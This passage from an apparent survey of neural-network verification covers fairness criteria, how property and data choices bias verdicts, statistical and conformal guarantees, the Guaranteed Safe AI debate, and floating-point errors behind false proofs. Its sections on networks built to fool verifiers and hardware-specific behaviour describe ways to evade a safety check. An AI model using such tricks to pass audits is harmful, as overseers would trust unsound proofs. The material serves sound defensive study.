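|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, wouldn't repay | 8 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 86% | 63% |

A sound verifier could prove that this network has equal error rates, and also that its approval rates are unequal and that an approval means different things in the two groups. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores also involved different measures of fairness. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk, and the developer replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups.

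A claim that a network is "verified unbiased" is incomplete without the fairness criterion, the protected attribute and, for group fairness, the population. The right criterion for a loan or a prison sentence depends on the law and on which errors do the most harm, so making verifiers faster doesn't help to choose it.

### What an auditor can use

Fairness proofs can be useful even though almost every network fails the strict test and no network can pass every test, because an auditor rarely needs a proof that a network is fair in general. For the loan rule, a verifier could report a precise finding that the lender can act on: the attribute never affects the decision below 0.7 or from 1 upwards, but it does for a specific applicant at 0.8.

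An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the network twice. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who said that with a hundred examples of a problem, it would be "much easier internally to get enough people to accept this". Developers can also use the regions with violations to decide where to improve the training data.

Auditors can also ask about particular groups, as Urban and colleagues did with networks trained on COMPAS data. They asked whether race mattered for people under 25. The median share of affected inputs was about three times as high in networks trained on data with deliberate racial bias as in networks trained on fair data. They also asked whether the number of previous offences mattered for white defendants. It did in both sets of networks, as expected of a score for the risk of reoffending. The tool reports both kinds of dependence in the same way, so the auditor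 has to judge which is discrimination.

Some counterexamples are unconvincing because they describe unlikely people. In one pair that Fairify found, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. An auditor should therefore look first for violations among people who resemble real applicants. All these verifiers for individual fairness need the network's weights, which a lender may refuse to hand over. Without them, an outside auditor can still test pairs of applicants and may find violations, but can't prove that a region of inputs has none.

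## How do the choice of property and the choice of data bias a verdict?

A sound proof covers every input in its region, but people choose the region and the property. Their choices can bias the verdict even if every proof is correct. Suppose an engineer measures how often a camera network is locally robust, meaning that it makes the same decision on all images close to a given photograph. The network is robust around 90% of daytime photographs and 30% of dusk photographs. With 900 daytime and 100 dusk photographs, the overall rate is 84%. With equal numbers it is 60%, and with daytime photographs alone it is 90%.

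The result also depends on which images are counted. One of Kaulen's image classifiers was provably correct and robust on 66.0% of all test images, which is 79% of those it classified correctly, and a developer could honestly publish either number.

### Which inputs to check

Ideally, the engineer would check every image the network will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this set the data manifold and argue that a specification should cover only it, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never occur. But engineers usually can't define the set mathematically, so they approximate it by drawing a small region around each training input.

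These regions are tiny. For grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, a region that lets every pixel change by at most one brightness step contains 3¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸⁹, of the 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images. A billion such regions would cover less than one part in 10¹⁹⁶⁸ of them. This comparison is too harsh, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. The share of realistic images covered would be a better measure, but calculating it requires the missing definition of a realistic image.

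Gaps and errors in the data carry over to the regions. If the data include no photographs of the road at dusk, no region covers those conditions. Dolcetti and colleagues add that sensors and human labellers make mistakes, and that few verification methods can prove anything interesting about a data set. If a network has learned a wrong label from such a mistake, a robustness proof may only confirm that the network repeats the mistake throughout the region.

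### What counts as a small change

The distance between two images should ideally reflect how similar they look to a person, according to Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. In practice, researchers use simple formulas. The four most common ones count the changed pixels, add up the changes, take the ordinary Euclidean distance, or take the largest single change. Here is what they give for three changes to a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

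| Change | Pixels changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel one step brighter | 1,024 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes one pixel wide move sideways by one pixel | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |

A proof that limits the largest change to 0.004 covers the first row but not the second, while a proof that allows one pixel to change freely does the reverse. Neither covers the shifted stripes, which a slight camera vibration could cause. A person would hardly notice the shift, yet the original and shifted images are as far apart as two images can be on all four measures.

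Huang and colleagues also describe a network that steered left instead of right after researchers added rain to the image. Rain changes many pixels by large amounts, but a human driver would still turn right. Engineers can describe rain or a shift with a formula that has a few parameters and verify the network over those parameters, but they have to choose the formula.

The choice of ε, the permitted distance, also affects the verdict. Fewer photographs pass as ε grows, and a large region may contain images that deserve a different label. Huang and colleagues define an error near a photograph as an image that a person would label the same way as the photograph but the network labels differently. A verifier can't consult a person's judgement, so it treats all images within ε as deserving the same label.

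### From a requirement to a range of numbers

Someone also has to translate requirements about aircraft or roads into numerical conditions. For the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead, someone had to decide which angles count as "straight ahead". If the limit were 3 degrees, the proof would not cover an intruder at 4 degrees.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the user's terms and the network's numbers the embedding gap. They describe a program with a learned component as a chain of functions. An embedding function e turns facts about the problem into numbers, the network f computes an output, and a function u turns that output into a decision for the rest of the program. A proof about the whole program then has three steps:

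1. The network f satisfies a condition on its input and output numbers.
2. Every network that satisfies this condition makes the required decisions when combined with e and u.
3. Every component that makes the required decisions keeps the whole program safe.

A network verifier checks a property over a range of numerical inputs, and the engineer must make sure that range represents the intended physical quantities. Suppose a network must report an obstacle whenever a sensor reads between 0 and 40 metres. Developers usually rescale inputs before training, here by the rule e(d) = (d − 50)/50, so the engineer uses the verifier to check inputs from −1 to −0.2. Later the developers retrain the network with the rule e(d) = d/100 but don't update the query. The same inputs now represent distances between −100 and −20 metres. The verifier may well prove the property, but only for distances at which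 no obstacle can be.

A translation can also make the verdict too pessimistic. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "yes" or "no" input that the network receives as 1 or 0. An exact query would treat the two values as separate cases, but ten such inputs already produce 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore usually allow every number from 0 to 1. A proof over this range still covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any input the network could receive.

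Such mistakes are hard to spot by reading the query. The robustness property for a single small image is one line of mathematics, but it takes a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB. In the programming language Vehicle, engineers write the property in the terms of the problem, together with e and u, and a compiler produces the query. Vehicle can also pass the result to Agda, a proof checker, where engineers can prove the third step. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of Vehicle, call it the only existing attempt to close the gap with a programming language. Vehicle helps when the input is a rescaled distance, but not when it is a camera image, because nobody can write down the function from the road to the pixels.

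### What sampling can add to a proof

A verifier returns "violated" both for a network that fails on 30% of a region and for one that fails on a millionth of it. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* distinguishes the two by estimating the probability that a random input violates the property. The method also works for larger networks than formal verification does. However, someone has to choose the input distribution, and that choice can also affect the result.

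Sampling can find a violation but can't rule one out. With 3,000 random inputs, a tester has a 0.3% chance of finding a violation that fills a millionth of the region. Missing it may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random in use, but not if an attacker can search for it, in which case a proof is worth the extra effort.

Statistical model checking applies sampling to systems that run over time. A simulator produces random runs of a formal model, and a program checks each run against the property. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Timo Gros and colleagues extended this to learned policies in a method called deep statistical model checking. As with COOL-MC, the environment is a Markov decision process and the network chooses the actions, but the simulator draws each next state from the model's probabilities. The share of runs that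 violate the property is the estimated probability of a violation.

COOL-MC builds every state that the policy can reach, while the simulator only has to remember the current run. The method therefore works for very large models, but the answer has a margin of error. To be within ε of the model's true probability with a confidence of 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For one percentage point and 95% confidence that is 18,445 runs, whatever the size of the network or the environment. The engineers still need a formal model that a computer can execute, and for a car in traffic they would have to write one.

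### When is such an estimate unbiased?

In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. The share of failing runs is unbiased if every run follows the model's probabilities and the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance.

Common testing habits can break these conditions. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and a tester stops at the first failure and estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs so far. Sometimes the first failure comes very early and the estimate is far too high, so the average estimate is 4.7%. Cutting runs short lowers the estimate instead. If the simulator stops each run after 1,000 steps and counts it as safe when it hasn't yet failed, the estimate leaves out every later failure.

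Choosing between networks also introduces bias. Suppose ten networks all fail in 1% of runs, and a developer tests each of them in 300 runs. There is a 40% chance that at least one shows no failures. If the developer picks that network and publishes its result, the published failure rate is zero. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of runs would correct this.

Even an unbiased estimate only gives the failure probability under the model. If the model leaves out rain, more runs will only make the estimate for dry roads more precise.

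### Rare failures

Simple sampling is very slow when failures are rare. Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly in one run out of 10,000, and the policy fails in 1% of those runs and never otherwise. The failure probability is one in a million, so simulating 50 million runs would produce only about 50 failures.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If P(r) is the real probability of a run r and Q(r) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate is

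p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(r)/Q(r) over all failing runs.

If the car ahead brakes suddenly in half of the simulated runs, each failure gets the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs the engineer can expect 5,000 cases of sudden braking and 50 failures, so the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. This takes a five-thousandth of the runs needed before to get the same number of failures.

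The estimate is unbiased only if the altered simulation can produce every run that fails in reality. If the engineer makes the car ahead brake in all the runs, the simulation cannot produce a failure on an empty road, and the estimate will be too low if such failures exist. The weights must also be right. If sudden braking is three times as common as the engineer believes, the true failure probability is three times the estimate.

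The statistical study of robustness uses a different technique, multi-level splitting, for rare failures. It estimates the probability of coming somewhat close to a violation, then the probability of getting closer from there, and so on, and multiplies the results. For example, three stages with a probability of 1% each give an overall probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of 1%.

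### Tests by day, driving by night

If engineers test a driving network 3,000 times and see no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation is the same as for PAC learning.

This conclusion applies only to the conditions the engineers sampled. Suppose 2% of the network's operation is at night and it fails in 10% of night cases, but all the tests were done in daytime. The true failure rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, twice the supposed limit. More daytime tests would make the mistake worse, because with 30,000 of them the engineers would claim a rate below 0.01%.

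If they had drawn the 3,000 tests at random from real operation, about 60 would have been at night. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the probability of seeing no failure in 3,000 tests is only 0.25%, so they would almost certainly have discovered the problem. A formal proof that covered only regions around daytime photographs wouldn't have helped them more than the daytime tests did.

The failure rate can also change after a fair test. If night driving grows from 2% to 10% of operation in winter, failures at night alone cause an overall rate of 1%, even though the network is unchanged. Engineers who keep separate results for day and night can calculate the new rate from the new shares. They can't do this with a single overall figure, just as a single table of perception errors hid the difference between bright and dark images of the taxiway.

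### Conformal guarantees

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines formal verification with conformal prediction, which puts a margin around each estimate without assuming anything about how the network works. For example, an engineer might have a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, and 99 images for which the true distance is known. The engineer calculates the error on each image and picks the 95th smallest. If it is 2.1 metres, the method guarantees that the error on the next image will be at most 2.1 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

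The new image brings the number of errors to 100. If all orders of the 100 images are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. Statisticians call such images exchangeable. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but 99 daytime images followed by one taken at night are not. Consecutive frames of a film usually aren't either, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

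The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Even if the 99 images include night driving in the right proportion of 2%, the margin could contain the true distance in 97% of daytime cases and never at night, and still contain it in 95% of cases overall.

A guarantee about single images is too weak for a whole journey, which contains thousands of them. The engineer can instead take the largest error in each of 99 recorded journeys and sort these errors. The next journey must then be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but the controller's own behaviour can break this assumption. If the controller brakes earlier because of the new margin, the car reaches different positions and the camera records different images. Engineers who know how much more common each condition has become can weight the old examples accordingly, as in importance sampling, but they can't do this for conditions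 that never occurred in their data.

### Which networks researchers verify

The literature as a whole also reflects choices about what to check. For *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) searched four digital libraries for research from 2020 to mid-2025 and selected 46 of 916 papers. Eleven deal with networks as controllers, five with policies from reinforcement learning, five with perception, four with recurrent networks and one with a chatbot. The list of applications doesn't include decisions about loans or jobs, but the search required words such as "safety-critical", which would exclude most work on fairness.

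The networks are small or medium-sized, and many evaluations use only small benchmarks from one field, with no test in real use. Nearly all the methods verify a network after training and don't use the result to improve it. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discuss their limitations, and six do so in part. A reader who collected the successes from these papers would therefore learn little about where the methods fail.

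The review has its own selection effects. Newcomb and Ochoa left out preprints and papers in other libraries, and their search required the words "testing" or "traditional verification". Much of the field's fastest work first appears as preprints, so the review may understate the size of the networks that current tools can handle.

Dolcetti and colleagues reach a similar judgement under the heading "Verified Models Are Not Real Models". They observe that researchers concentrate on layered networks with functions such as ReLU and publish little on recurrent networks and transformers. Many language models are also closed, so outsiders can't get the weights that a verifier needs. VNN-COMP includes two small vision transformers, but these are far from the models in daily use. The single chatbot study in the review shows the same limit. Its monitor checks whether a conversation follows a fixed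 protocol, but it needs a structured summary of each request, which many chatbots don't produce.

Dolcetti and colleagues also criticise the habit of verifying models instead of systems. Few methods examine data preparation, although an error there can undermine a proof about the network. Before citing a proof, a developer therefore has to check whether it covers the same kind of network and the same input preparation as the product.

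### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Some researchers want to go much further and prove that advanced AI systems will not cause serious harm. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, propose a method with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. This is Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P, with E extended from a road or a runway to everything the system might affect. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

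Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. Nobody has models of cells or societies that are accurate enough to prove what an AI system's actions will cause. Even with a perfect model, the proof would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take. Hardware can also wear out or be tampered with, so people would have to keep inspecting the machine to know the proof still applied.

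Defenders of the proposal reply that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. The sprung cart from an earlier section supports them. Its position followed the rule x' = 0.5x + 0.5y, and the proof that it stays on the rail also works if the first factor is any number from 0 to 0.5, so the engineers need only a range for the strength of the spring. But wide ranges cause false alarms, as Seshia and colleagues themselves warned for city traffic.

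Another reply is to start with narrow tasks in settings that engineers already model well, such as balancing an electricity grid. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler controller when the two differ. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, set up its Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to develop this approach.

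Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to a model, but they disagree about how good models can become for the dangers that matter most. For grids and vehicles, the replies are convincing in principle, though the closed-loop proofs in ARCH-COMP still involve networks with at most a thousand neurons. Dickson's objection is much stronger for an AI system that could help someone design a pathogen or persuade people to do harm. A conservative model of those dangers would have to include biology and human behaviour, and it might overestimate the dangers so much that no useful system could pass.

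## Can the verifier's own answer be wrong?

A verifier can report "proved" for a property that fails in use, even if people chose the property and the data well. The network may calculate differently in use than in the proof. The verifier may also make rounding errors, or its code may have a bug.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs in the earlier sections mostly treat a network as a function on real numbers, where the order of additions doesn't matter. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every operation. A 32-bit float, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring floats are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. As a result,

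(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but
1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

Suppose a detector adds these three numbers to get its score for "obstacle", and its score for "nothing" is 0.5. In real arithmetic, "obstacle" wins by 1 to 0.5. A program that adds the numbers in the second order also reports "obstacle", but one that adds them in the first order reports "nothing". A proof that "obstacle" wins would hold for the mathematical function but not for that program.

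The numbers in a real network rarely differ this much in size, so the errors are usually tiny. Just above 1, neighbouring floats are about 0.0000001 apart. But a layer may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor adds many of them in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. Two machines can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same weights and image, which can change the network's answer when the two highest scores are almost equal.

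Verifiers can also interpret the file that stores the network differently. They usually read networks in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody has formally defined what its operations compute. The documentation they examined describes convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the language for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so developers wrote their own programs to read it, and these accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made programs for reading it. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

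### Images that a proof had ruled out

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate robustness proofs in practice. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, which in theory always gives the right answer. They used two small networks, one that classified handwritten digits and one that classified small colour photographs, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

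For each test, they took an image around which MIPVerify had proved the network robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the permitted region around the darkened image for the point where the network came closest to a wrong decision. In real arithmetic, the decision at this point is correct by a tiny margin. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran the actual program to see whether rounding would change the decision.

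They repeated this for 32 images from each data set and five ways of computing the convolutional layers, all available in the software library PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 attempts produced a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out:

| Method of computing the layers | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
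| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including 32 with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. In 18 cases the random changes weren't necessary, because the program already misclassified the point closest to a wrong decision.

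Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs. But an attacker can look for such images too. Errors also occur without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier observations that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally produced wrong results on large benchmarks.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, to allow for error, guarantees nothing. Nobody has shown that the error is always smaller than the difference between the two distances, and for some networks it may be much larger.

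### Networks built to pass the check

Misleading a verifier is easier for someone who supplies the network as well as the images. This could happen if a company used a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside developer.

Jia and Rinard tested this with CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original digit images but around none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were looser than MIPVerify's and left a margin. Jia and Rinard then built a network to exploit rounding. CROWN proved it robust around a chosen input, yet they found misclassified inputs nearby for all five methods of computing the layers. The verifier had merged several layers into one to save time. This is exact in real arithmetic, but the merged layer rounds differently from the separate layers in the running program.

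In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier to craft networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. The attack relies on numerical weaknesses in the mixed-integer solver, so it doesn't carry over to verifiers that use carefully rounded bounds.

A verifier that makes no rounding errors can still approve a dangerous network. Rounding differs between machines, so an attacker can design a network that behaves well in real arithmetic and on most computers but swaps its two classes on one particular system. A verifier that models the network in real arithmetic will approve it, and the proof will be correct for that model. Engineers can find the problem only by accounting for the program and the machine that will run it.

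### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A programming mistake in a verifier can go unnoticed if nobody knows the right answers. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. None of the competing tools found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark that includes properties they knew to be false. They trained 26 small networks, with at most 75 input numbers each, to classify random data. For each network they chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample close to each. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin and to classify other nearby points correctly. Ten further inputs per network had no planted counterexample, so that developers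 couldn't assume every property was false.

The planted points had to be hard to find, because verifiers usually search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Zhou and colleagues attacked each network with two strong search methods, one of which made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither method found. In two networks they examined more closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, while the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5.

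They then ran four verifiers for up to 100 seconds per property. Every proof of one of the 206 false properties was an error:

| Verifier | False properties tested | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
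| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The last two rows have fewer properties because these tools didn't support the vision transformers. PyRAT made no errors, but it proved fewer properties. On networks with one convolutional layer, it proved 25% of the properties without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when splitting on neurons.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT erred only on networks with a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which handled the usual configuration of this layer but returned wrong bounds for others without a warning. The library's developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool interacted with an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

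No verifier gave a false proof on the plain ReLU networks without averaging layers, which suggests that these tools are reliable on common designs. But a benchmark can only expose mistakes in the kinds of layers it contains. A tool that runs out of time also passes, so a good result may only mean that the tool rarely finished a proof.

Planted counterexamples can expose false proofs, but they can't show whether a tool wrongly rejects true properties. Manino's logic-puzzle benchmark, described earlier, tests for both errors because it includes properties known to hold.

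Developers can also build a check into the verifier. The tool ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. If the computed upper bound for a neuron is 2 and a sample run produces 2.3, the bounds are wrong. This check takes little computation and doesn't require knowing whether the property holds, but it can miss a mistake that affects only rare inputs.

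### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for the same ten properties when they split on neurons, because both used the same faulty library. An engineer who ran both tools would have taken the second result as confirmation of the first.

Two verifiers are much more likely to be wrong about the same property if they share a fault. Suppose each of two tools wrongly proves 1% of false properties. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of false properties. If half of each tool's errors come from a shared library, both will be wrong on at least 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

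Several tools in VNN-COMP 2026 share software, techniques or developers. According to the descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected, α,β-CROWN and the baseline SuperSimple both build on auto_LiRPA, while Bright and Vibecheck use related techniques in their own code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all use the commercial solver Gurobi. One university team developed both NNV and its successor n2v, and another entered both nnenum and Vibecheck. The new ready-made VNN-LIB readers will prevent differences in how tools read the format, but if many tools adopt the same reader, a mistake in it could affect them all.

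Agreement between tools is more convincing if they use different methods, code and solvers, and safety standards call for independent checks for similar reasons. But independent tools can still share an assumption. If they all model the network in real arithmetic, none will detect an error caused by rounding in the running program.

Disagreement between tools is more informative, because an engineer can run the network on the reported counterexample. But this may not settle which tool is right if the counterexample is very close to the boundary. Suppose the property is "y stays below 1" and one tool reports an input with y = 0.9999995. With a tolerance of one millionth, as in one of the 2025 scorings of VNN-COMP, this input counts as a counterexample, although another tool may have correctly proved the property.

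### Rounding outward

A verifier can keep rounding errors from making its bounds wrong by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3. With ordinary rounding, it computes 0.333 + 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.999, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the sum is below 1. With outward rounding, it stores 1/3 as the range from 0.333 to 0.334, and the sum becomes the range from 0.999 to 1.01, which contains the true value, 1. However, the verifier has to compute two bounds and can't prove some true statements, such as that the sum is below 1.005.

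To cover the running program as well, the bounds must also allow for the program's rounding. A standard estimate says that when a computer adds n floats in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit floats. For the three numbers in the obstacle example, this allows an error of about 24, although the real error was at most 1. For a thousand numbers between −1 and 1, it allows up to 0.06. Most rounding errors partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. The verifier has to widen its bounds in every layer, which may leave a true property undecided.

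PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. They entered it in VNN-COMP 2026 on a machine with a GPU, but their description doesn't say that it accounts for these errors on a GPU. The fastest computations may therefore have a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on how the network program does its arithmetic. The estimate above covers ordinary sums in any order, but not the Winograd method, which computes different intermediate values. Jia and Rinard warn that such methods, or hardware that uses less precise numbers, would invalidate the proof or require a new analysis. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which network programs their results cover.

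Exact fractions would remove all rounding from the verifier, but they take a lot of computation. If each weight has 24 binary digits, the product of one weight from each of six layers can need 144, and a verifier has to handle many such products. Every calculation that prepares the problem for the solver would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a network program that calculates exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

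### Proof logs and verified checkers

A verifier can also record its proof for another program to check. Marabou can produce such proofs, and researchers have built a separately verified checker for them.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from an earlier section shows what a log contains. To prove that y is at most 1 for x between −1 and 1, the verifier considers the phases of the two ReLUs. If the first is active and the second inactive, a counterexample would have to satisfy

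y − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.

Adding the first two inequalities gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. For each case, the log records which inequalities to add and what number to multiply each one by. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a combination exists whenever linear inequalities contradict each other.

The checker repeats the additions and confirms that the cases leave no gaps. It doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, which makes it feasible to prove the checker itself correct. It can also use exact fractions. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the log won't contain a valid contradiction and the checker will reject the log.

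Writing and checking the log takes longer as the number of cases grows, so it adds the most time to the hardest proofs. A proof that splits every case in two, twenty times over, needs about a million separate contradictions, and each may involve the inequalities for hundreds of neurons. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing methods for producing such logs are tied to a particular verifier, so they can't be used to test most other tools.

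A valid log doesn't cover rounding in the running network, but engineers can allow for it with a safety margin. If they can show that rounding changes each score by at most 0.06, a proof that the right label always leads by more than 0.12 guarantees that it also leads in the running network. But they need to bound the rounding error through all the layers, and a network with narrower leads won't pass.

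### Whole numbers and the network's code

Another remedy is to change the network so that rounding errors disappear. In a quantized network, weights and intermediate values can take only evenly spaced values. If all weights and inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/16, every product and sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. If the computer's error is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. For example, a computed value of 0.1446 becomes 37/256, regardless of the order in which the computer added the products. Jia and Rinard give the general rule that the spacing between exact results must be more than twice the largest possible error.

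Binary networks take this idea furthest by limiting weights or intermediate values to −1 and 1. VNN-COMP includes three such networks for traffic signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The most accurate recognised 96.5% of the German test signs, but 2,368 of its parameters were not binary. The only one with purely binary parameters recognised 81.5%. It also received much smaller images, so the binary parameters may not account for the whole difference.

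Quantized networks can also run entirely on integers. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, both sums from the obstacle example give 1, because integer addition doesn't round. The program only has to keep every intermediate result below about 2.1 billion, the largest number that fits in 32 bits.

A software model checker can examine the program directly, whether it uses integers or floats. The tool ESBMC translates a C program and a property into a formula about individual bits, and a solver then searches for an input that violates the property. In this formula, every addition rounds as it does on the processor and happens in the order the code specifies. ESBMC would therefore distinguish the program that computes 0 in the obstacle example from the one that computes 1. Sena and colleagues have used ESBMC to check quantized networks.

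Modelling rounded arithmetic exactly makes the problem much larger. A single layer with 250 inputs and 250 neurons has 62,500 multiplications, each of which becomes a small circuit in the formula. The shortcuts that make other verifiers fast are also harder to use, because they rely on rules of algebra that don't hold for rounded arithmetic. The proof still assumes that the compiler preserves the order of the additions, which some optimisation settings allow it to change.

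NeuroCodeBench is a collection of neural networks and their building blocks, written as C programs, for testing software verifiers. In the trial mentioned in the first section, which used these programs, most verdicts were inconclusive and some were wrong. Checking the code removes the gap between the proved function and the running program, but an engineer would still need a way to check the verifiers' verdicts.

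## What place do these proofs have in system design and certification?

An aviation or road-safety authority has to decide whether a whole vehicle is acceptably safe. A proof about a neural network covers only the numerical inputs and outputs of one component, so developers have to show how it bears on the safety of the vehicle.

### From a requirement to the safety argument

Suppose a network decides how hard a vehicle brakes, using the vehicle's speed and the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The system requirement is that the vehicle stops before reaching a stationary obstacle. A limiter keeps the speed at or below 15 metres per second, the distance sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre, and the brakes respond within half a second, including the wait for the next sensor reading.

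At 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels up to 7.5 metres before the brakes respond. If it then decelerates by at least 5 m/s², it needs at most another 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, for a total of 30 metres. The engineers add one metre for the sensor error and one as a margin. Under the resulting contract, the network must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² whenever the measured distance is at most 32 metres and the speed is at most 15 metres per second.

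The verifier needs this contract in the network's own units. If the developers divide distances by 100, speeds by 20 and decelerations by 10, the property is

for all x₁ in [0, 0.32] and x₂ in [0, 0.75], f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 0.5.

The engineers run the verifier and record its result, version and settings, along with the network file and the query. Without this record, nobody could tell later whether the proof applies to the network in the vehicle.

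The result then enters the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which each claim branches into narrower claims until evidence supports every branch. In this example, the narrowest claims are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network commands a deceleration of at least 5 in the stated ranges | Verifier's proof |
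| The vehicle's speed never exceeds 15 metres per second | Proof or tests of the limiter |
| The sensor detects every obstacle by 31 metres | Tests |
| The sensor's error is at most 1 metre | Measurements |
| The brakes respond within half a second | Timing analysis |
| The brakes achieve the commanded deceleration | Road tests |

The network proof supports only the first row. On ice, the last claim is false, so the vehicle may hit the obstacle even though the proof is correct.

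The University of York's guidance calls the step from requirement to property "requirement encoding". It requires knowledge of both the application and the technology, because part of the intent behind requirements is unstated. Under the guidance, properties should also be meaningful in context. For a self-driving car, robustness to different weather matters more than robustness to different image contrast.

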